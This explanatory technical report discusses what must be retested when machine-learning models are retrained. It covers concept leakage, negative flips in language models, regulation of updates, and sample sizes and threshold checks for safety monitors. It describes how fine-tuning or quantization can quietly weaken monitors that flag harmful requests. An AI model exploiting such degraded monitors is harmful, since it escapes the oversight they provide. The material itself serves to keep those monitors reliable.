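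Developers can also do without internal interfaces and verify the complete network. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that the end-to-end systems that drive best are the hardest to divide into the separate failure modes that safety standards expect. They trained four small networks to steer a simulated car at 20 miles per hour. At each point on a route they rendered a clear image and a second image from the same position in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended the two:

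x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

A verification tool computed how far the steering could move for every value of s at once, whereas a driving test tries one value at a time. To decide how much movement is safe, Ghalan and colleagues used the 0.668 metres between the side of a centred car and the edge of its lane. A constant steering error Δδ that lasts T seconds moves the car sideways by about

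v²T²Δδ / 2L,

where v is the speed and L is the distance between the axles. With their value of T, the largest safe error is 0.84 degrees. The calculation found conditions that defeated a network trained only on clear images, without anyone having to drive in them.

Engineers could repeat this check for every retrained network, since it doesn't depend on what any hidden layer represents. On one of the two roads, a calculation covering 133 positions took minutes on a single graphics processor. But the networks were tiny by current standards, with about 5,000 to 102,000 ReLU units, and controlled only the steering. Ghalan and colleagues estimated T from how long steering errors lasted when their own networks drove, so a retrained network might need a new value of T.

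### Leakage through a named variable

An interface made of named variables seems to avoid the problem of unlabelled vectors. The upstream part might send the position of each car, or the probability that a pedestrian is ahead, instead of several thousand numbers. A network of this type is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people have chosen and labelled, then computes its answer from those predictions alone.

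The names describe what the upstream part should send. They do not prevent it from sending something else as well. Developers often train both parts together by minimising

L = L_task(h(c), y) + λ · L_concepts(c, labels),

where c = g(x) is the list of predicted concepts and y is the correct answer. The second term pulls each prediction towards its label. The first term falls whenever c helps h to find the right answer, whether or not the useful information belongs under the concept's name. Training can therefore hide extra information in the exact values of c, and h can learn to use it. This is called leakage.

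Koh and colleagues, who gave these models their name in 2020, tested them on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 named attributes, such as wing colour. When they trained the upstream part to predict the attributes and the downstream part to identify the species from the true attribute labels, the complete system misidentified about 24 per cent of the birds. The error was about the same when they trained the downstream part on the upstream part's predictions. It fell to about 20 per cent when they trained both parts together, although the attribute predictions hardly improved. An ordinary network without named attributes misidentified about 18 per cent.

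The benefit seems to come from letting the species loss change the upstream part. If the downstream part had only needed to adapt to the upstream part's mistakes, the second method would have helped too. Leakage is a likely explanation, but the experiment did not measure it directly. Joint training may also have moved the remaining mistakes to attributes that matter less.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested this more directly in 2021. They used two concepts, whether a handwritten digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5, to tell odd digits from even ones among the other eight. Both concepts are false for all eight, so their true values are useless for the task. Yet a classifier given the predicted values did clearly better than guessing, because those values varied slightly with the shape of the digit.

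Retraining can make a fixed interface unsafe by changing the hidden part of the message while the named part stays correct. Suppose a camera network reports p, the probability that a pedestrian is ahead, to a learned planner that receives nothing else. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 14 metres to stop on a dry road, where it slows by 7 metres per second every second, and about 24 metres on a wet road, where it slows by only 4. During joint training, the camera network learns to report 0.90 for a pedestrian on a dry road and 0.99 for one on a wet road. The planner learns to brake 14 metres away at 0.90 and 25 metres away at 0.99.

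The developers then retrain only the camera network, and the two values swap. The pedestrian detector still gives every pedestrian a probability above 0.5 and every empty road one below 0.5, so its accuracy is unchanged. But on a wet road the planner now receives 0.90 and starts to brake 14 metres from the pedestrian, so the car is still travelling at about 32 km/h when it reaches them.

The planner was already at fault before the update. Bagheri's definition of a contract requires the consumer to respond correctly to every value that is valid for a given meaning. Both 0.90 and 0.99 mean that a pedestrian is ahead, but the planner treated them as information about the road. Engineers can look for this fault without retraining anything by keeping the scene fixed, replacing the reported value with another valid one, and checking whether the plan changes for a reason that the variable's name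 doesn't cover.

An output that represents a physical quantity can also carry unrelated information. Hawkins's requirement lets the detector place a sign up to 1.2 metres from its true position. If a downstream part can distinguish steps of 10 centimetres, that tolerance allows 25 different positions along one axis, enough to carry more than four bits of unrelated information. In Hawkins's example, the detector's output goes into an object database and a decision framework. If both are programmed, they will treat the offset as error, but a learned planner trained on the detector's output could come to depend on it.

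Rounding p to "yes" or "no" would close the channel in the pedestrian example, but it also discards genuine uncertainty, and the pattern of errors in a long list of yes-or-no attributes can still carry hidden information. Training the downstream part on true labels keeps it from learning a private code, but in the bird experiment the separately trained system was less accurate than the jointly trained one. Adding a named variable for road wetness would be better for the pedestrian example, since the planner needs that information anyway. However, developers can't foresee every such variable, which is one reason they adopted learned interfaces.

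A name can also change its meaning without any leakage. Hawkins requires labellers to draw each box around the entire sign, including any hidden part. If a new team drew boxes around only the visible part, the box for a sign whose left half is hidden would be half as wide. A retrained detector could reproduce the new boxes perfectly, but a downstream part that estimates distance from width would place the sign twice as far away. To fix a variable's meaning, engineers therefore have to fix both its name and how people label it, and check that the downstream part uses only what the name covers.

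### How regulators treat retraining

Laws on AI products mostly regulate changes according to whether the maker planned them and whether the product still meets its requirements. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

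In guidance finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA asks makers of AI software to include three parts in such a plan: a description of the intended modifications, a protocol for making and validating them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and how the update reaches users. For instance, a maker might plan to retrain a scan-reading model on images from new hospitals and commit in advance to a minimum accuracy.

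The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk AI, or a change in the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

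The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Cars are mostly outside these rules because the Act leaves them to vehicle-approval legislation. Under UN Regulation 156, which is part of that system, carmakers must assess whether a software update affects anything that a vehicle's approval covers.

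Both the American and European approaches allow a maker to retrain a model without repeating the whole approval. Neither treats a change in the latent representation as important in itself. That is reasonable for a product whose parts exchange only specified outputs, since nothing else depends on the hidden layers. It is risky if another part reads those layers directly. For example, a scan-reading model might have a separate detector that reads one of its hidden layers and warns doctors about unfamiliar images. Retraining could improve the model's accuracy and satisfy every criterion in the plan, yet make the detector warn doctors at the wrong times.

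The amount of retraining is no better as a legal test. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. The Commission designed this rule to assign responsibility, not to detect technical damage. Training a LoRA adapter uses a tiny fraction of that computing power, yet such adapters damaged many of the monitors in Duan's benchmark.

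In the plan, makers can list every monitor, database and learned module that reads one of the main model's hidden layers, and set an acceptance criterion for each alongside the main model's accuracy target. For the detector of unfamiliar images, the plan could require a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate on a stored set of images, measured with the retrained model. If the detector fails either requirement, the maker refits it or withholds the update.

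## Which tests must be repeated after retraining?

A change control plan can set an acceptance criterion for every component that reads a hidden layer, but developers still have to decide which earlier test results they can keep after retraining, based on what each test measured.

| What the result depends on | Example | What a pass on the old model implies about the new one | What to rerun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
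| End-to-end behaviour | Accuracy on labelled images | Average accuracy is probably similar if the data and recipe are, but any single answer may change | The same test, compared input by input |
| Values at fixed coordinates | A fixed probe, a range check, a label on one neuron | Almost nothing after training from scratch; a plausible first guess after light fine-tuning | Every such check, on the new vectors |
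| Information that a refitted reader can recover | Accuracy of a newly trained probe | The information is probably still there if the task needs it | Fit a new probe and test it on unseen labelled examples |
| Joint behaviour of two particular versions | A search model and the language model that reads its results | Nothing reliable about a pair in which either part is new | Tests of the assembled pair |

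The test inputs, the pass marks and any labels that describe only the input carry over in all four cases. A proof about the downstream part also carries over if that part is unchanged and the new upstream part meets the old contract.

Passing one kind of test is little evidence that a network will pass the others. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave language models six pairs of names and words, followed by distracting text, and asked which word went with one of the names. At the end of its training, Pythia-1.4B answered 272 of 400 questions wrongly, but a probe of its hidden state found the right word in 225 of those 272 cases. An end-to-end test would not have shown that the right word could be read from the hidden state.

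Comparing a frozen probe with a refitted one after an update shows how much of the lost performance refitting can recover. Suppose the frozen probe's AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.70, and a refitted probe reaches 0.85. Refitting recovers 0.15 of the 0.20 lost, and the remaining 0.05 is no longer available to a linear probe. For a fair comparison, the refitted probe needs enough labels. In Mutlu's experiment, the gap in probe accuracy between training histories was largest when labels were scarce.

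It is easy to lose track of which pairs of networks have been tested together. Three versions of a camera network and four versions of a planner make twelve possible pairs, and a company may have tested only four of them. If it then withdraws a faulty planner but keeps the new camera network, it may end up with an untested pair, even though both parts passed tests in other pairs.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

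After long training on identical data, Mutlu's paired networks differed by 0.18 points in accuracy and disagreed on 2.93 per cent of 10,000 test images, on average. Suppose the more accurate network replaces the other. Let a be the number of images that are newly wrong, b the number newly right, and c the number that both networks get wrong in different ways. Then

b − a = 18 and a + b + c = 293.

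The retrained network can get up to about 137 images wrong that the original got right, in which case it gets about 155 right that the original got wrong. The first number can't be much below 125, because the two networks mostly got different images wrong.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a negative flip as an input that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. It calculates the rate by dividing the number of negative flips by the total number of inputs. Other researchers divide by the number the old model got right, which gives a higher rate, especially if the old model was often wrong.

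The flips also show how uncertain the gain in accuracy is. Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, give a 95 per cent interval for the net gain over n inputs,

(b − a) ± 1.96·√(a + b − (b − a)²/n).

For the numbers above, this is 18 ± 33, so the test can't show that the update raised accuracy, although it does show that well over a hundred answers got worse.

To study what happens when a search system replaces one of its parts, Irankhah and Arif replaced a keyword search with a neural one called E5 and compared the two on 3,452 questions. The number of questions with a relevant passage in the top ten results rose from 1,600 to 2,959. E5 succeeded on 1,422 questions where the keyword search had failed, and failed on 63 where it had succeeded. The rate of new failures depended on how many relevant passages the reader needed. On a set of questions that draw on several passages, E5 failed on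 2.4 per cent of the keyword search's successes if one relevant passage was enough, and on 12.3 per cent if the reader needed all of them.

### Reducing negative flips

Yan and colleagues trained a small image classifier twice on the same data. Both runs had an error rate of about 30 per cent, but 6.44 per cent of all test images were negative flips from the first run to the second. To reduce this, they added a term to the second run's loss:

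Σ [α + β·1(old model right on xᵢ)] · ½‖φ_new(xᵢ) − φ_old(xᵢ)‖².

Here φ is the vector of logits, and the bracket gives extra weight to images that the old model classified correctly, so the new model learns to match the old one mainly on those images. This method, focal distillation, reduced negative flips to 2.35 per cent and left the error rate almost unchanged, at 30.47 per cent compared with 30.29. Giving those images more weight in the ordinary loss reduced negative flips only to 5.72 per cent.

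Backward-compatible training, which makes new vectors work with an old database, left the rate at 6.39 per cent, so compatible vectors evidently don't guarantee consistent answers. Replacing both models with ensembles that average many networks gave the lowest rate, 1.70 per cent, but each ensemble had about 16 times as many parameters. Both runs in the experiment also used the same design and data, so there was no real improvement to preserve.

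Adding classes makes the problem worse. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that new classes shrink the margins between the old ones, so a slight shift in a boundary can change an answer the model used to give with high confidence.

### Negative flips in language models

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows rates for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, calculated over the questions the old model got right.

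| Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Right before | Now wrong | Negative flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +7.5 | 3,437 | 180 | 5.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 | 125 | 15 | 12.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.8 | 296 | 40 | 13.5% |

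The high rate on MMLU-Pro probably includes some questions the old model had guessed correctly by luck, because the models had to answer without working through the problem and the old model was right only 41.5 per cent of the time. But a low rate for one update doesn't guarantee a low rate for another. On GSM8K, an update to Mistral raised accuracy by 12.7 points, yet the new model failed 23.6 per cent of the questions the old one had answered correctly.

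Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each version of a model each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times to separate lasting changes from luck. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the share of right answers reliably rose on 15.3 per cent of questions and fell on 12.7 per cent. Cacioli's threshold for "reliably" is lenient, since a question that both versions answer correctly half the time would pass it by luck in about half of all comparisons. But 84 per cent of the changes were by at least four answers in ten, which luck would produce in only about one such comparison in nine, so most of the changes are probably real. Qwen3 got worse at law but improved in the other three subjects.

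Asking each question once is a poor substitute for asking it repeatedly. In an update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, a single run flagged 329 changed answers, but 83 of these were not reliable changes over ten runs. It also missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes, though the lenient threshold probably inflates the number missed.

The old model's uncertainty is more useful for choosing which questions to retest on some benchmarks than on others. Sheng and Lu found that the old model's low confidence predicted negative flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.84 across five updates. On HumanEval the AUCs were 0.44 to 0.64, sometimes worse than guessing. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model. In three trials this changed accuracy by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points, even though they had chosen the warning signals after seeing the results.

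### Equal on the test set, different elsewhere

Two models that perform equally well on ordinary test data can still behave differently when conditions change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. An arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, may determine which of these models the developers get.

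In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On average, two copies disagreed on 16 per cent of the ordinary pictures and on 51 per cent of pictures from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly predicted accuracy on corrupted ones, so choosing the copy with the best test score would not reliably find the most robust one.

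A fine-tuned speech model shows the same problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned it six times from identical weights with different random seeds. Its word error rate varied by 0.04 points between runs on held-out recordings like those used in training, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. The run that did best on the first test did worst on the second. Training on more hours of more varied speech reduced the variation between seeds on most measures of fairness between groups of speakers, but did not remove it.

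A larger test set does not remove the variation between training runs. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded a test of accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the sampling interval for their measure of inequality became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. Adding recordings makes the measurement of one trained model more precise, but it doesn't make the result of the next training run predictable.

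D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a stated requirement that ordinary accuracy does not measure. For a pedestrian detector, engineers could score it separately on dark and bright scenes, test it with a new camera, or change only a pedestrian's coat and see whether the detection disappears. They need to repeat these tests for every retrained version, because a model trained with a different random seed may fail a stress test that the earlier one passed.

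### How many test cases does a monitor need?

Suppose a monitor catches a share p of attacks, and its developers want to know p to within d with 95 per cent confidence. The usual approximation for the number of independent test cases is

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d².

For a detection rate, or recall, near 0.8 and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 attacks. For a false-alarm rate near 1 per cent and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.0099 / 0.000004, or about 9,500 harmless prompts. The second sample is much larger because a useful margin around such a small rate has to be small too.

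Detecting a large change takes fewer cases. On 1,000 harmless prompts, a monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate raises about 10 alerts, and one whose rate has doubled raises about 20. If developers investigate at 16 or more alerts, they will catch a doubling about 84 per cent of the time, and will investigate about 5 per cent of the time when the rate has not changed.

Developers should measure the false-alarm rate on a different set of prompts from the one they used to set the threshold. On the original set, the rate would be 1 per cent because the threshold was chosen to produce that result. A threshold set on 1,000 prompts can easily have a true false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.5 to 1.7 per cent.

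Comparing the old and new systems is more precise when both are tested on the same attacks. If the new system misses 20 of 246 attacks that the old one caught, and catches 8 that the old one missed, recall has fallen by 4.9 percentage points. The formula for paired results gives a margin of error of 4.2 points, so the fall is probably real. With a separate set of 246 attacks for each system, the margin would be about 7 points and the result would be inconclusive.

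The 246 attacks must also be independent. If they are ten rewordings each of about 25 attacks, and results for rewordings of the same attack have a correlation of 0.5, they give only as much precision as about 45 independent attacks. Developers who want the same precision for each of five kinds of attack need 246 of each. For rare and serious cases, a rule of thumb is that if n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 300 independent tests without a failure suggest a rate below about 1 per cent.

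Published tests often fall short of these numbers. Duan reports recall at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, but each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so that rate depends on the one or two highest-scoring negatives. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an evaluation that ranked models differently when it was expanded from 36 samples to 500.

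### A procedure for revalidation

Engineers can start by recording each reader together with the exact model on which they tested it, which makes the later comparisons possible. The record should include both sets of weights, the layer, the number format, the input template, the threshold and the test results. Verma considers it ordinary practice to keep such records and to run formal checks before a new model goes into use. None of the studies covered here measured how many failures these practices prevent, so the recommendation to keep records rests on engineering judgement.

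The kind of update can then determine how much to test.

| Update | Minimum check | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same weights, new batch size or number format | A sample of verdicts | One study of three models |
| Quantization | Spot checks of monitors, full checks of feature labels | Tests on two models for monitors and two for features |
| Fine-tuning, including LoRA | Every fixed reader and its threshold | Duan; Shire and Kim |
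| A supplier's new version, or long further training | As for fine-tuning, plus a refitted probe | Shire and Kim; experiments on small models |
| Training from scratch | Refit or realign every reader before use | Direct transfer failed in nearly all tests |

The ordering has experimental support. For example, Duan's contrast between quantization and fine-tuning held when the threshold for a large drop varied from 0.03 to 0.07 AUC. The exact checks in each row, however, are a judgement.

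Next, engineers can compare the change with the noise floor, which is the difference between reruns of the same recipe. For Yan and colleagues' small classifier, the noise floor was a negative-flip rate of 6.44 per cent. If a new version had a rate of 6 per cent, engineers would have no reason to blame its new data, although users would still face the new mistakes. The evidence that reruns differ is strong, but how many reruns a company should pay for is a judgement, and it may not be able to afford any for a very large model.

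The test for each monitor should cover both the ranking and the threshold. This step has the most direct evidence, since Shire and Kim found large changes in false alarms with almost no change in AUC. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. A concurrent study they cite found that this works only if the prompts come from the same population as the original prompts. Resetting the threshold also doesn't restore detection. Duan's harmful-request monitor lost a median of only 0.024 in AUC, but its recall at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 points, although this estimate relies on a small number of negatives. Engineers therefore have to measure recall on known attacks after resetting the threshold.

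Teams also need to retest the false-alarm rate after a repair that realigns new vectors with the old ones. Shire and Kim made this repair and kept the old threshold. Realignment preserved the AUC, but the false-alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a general linear map, and in 13 of 27 with a map limited to rotations and reflections.

The final tests of a repaired interface should use whole categories of rare input that the engineers left out when they fitted the map. Marincat's experiment supports this step. Which categories to leave out and how many failures to tolerate depend on the harm a failure could do. If the repaired interface fails, the engineers can go back to the old version, but they should restore both parts of the pair they recorded.
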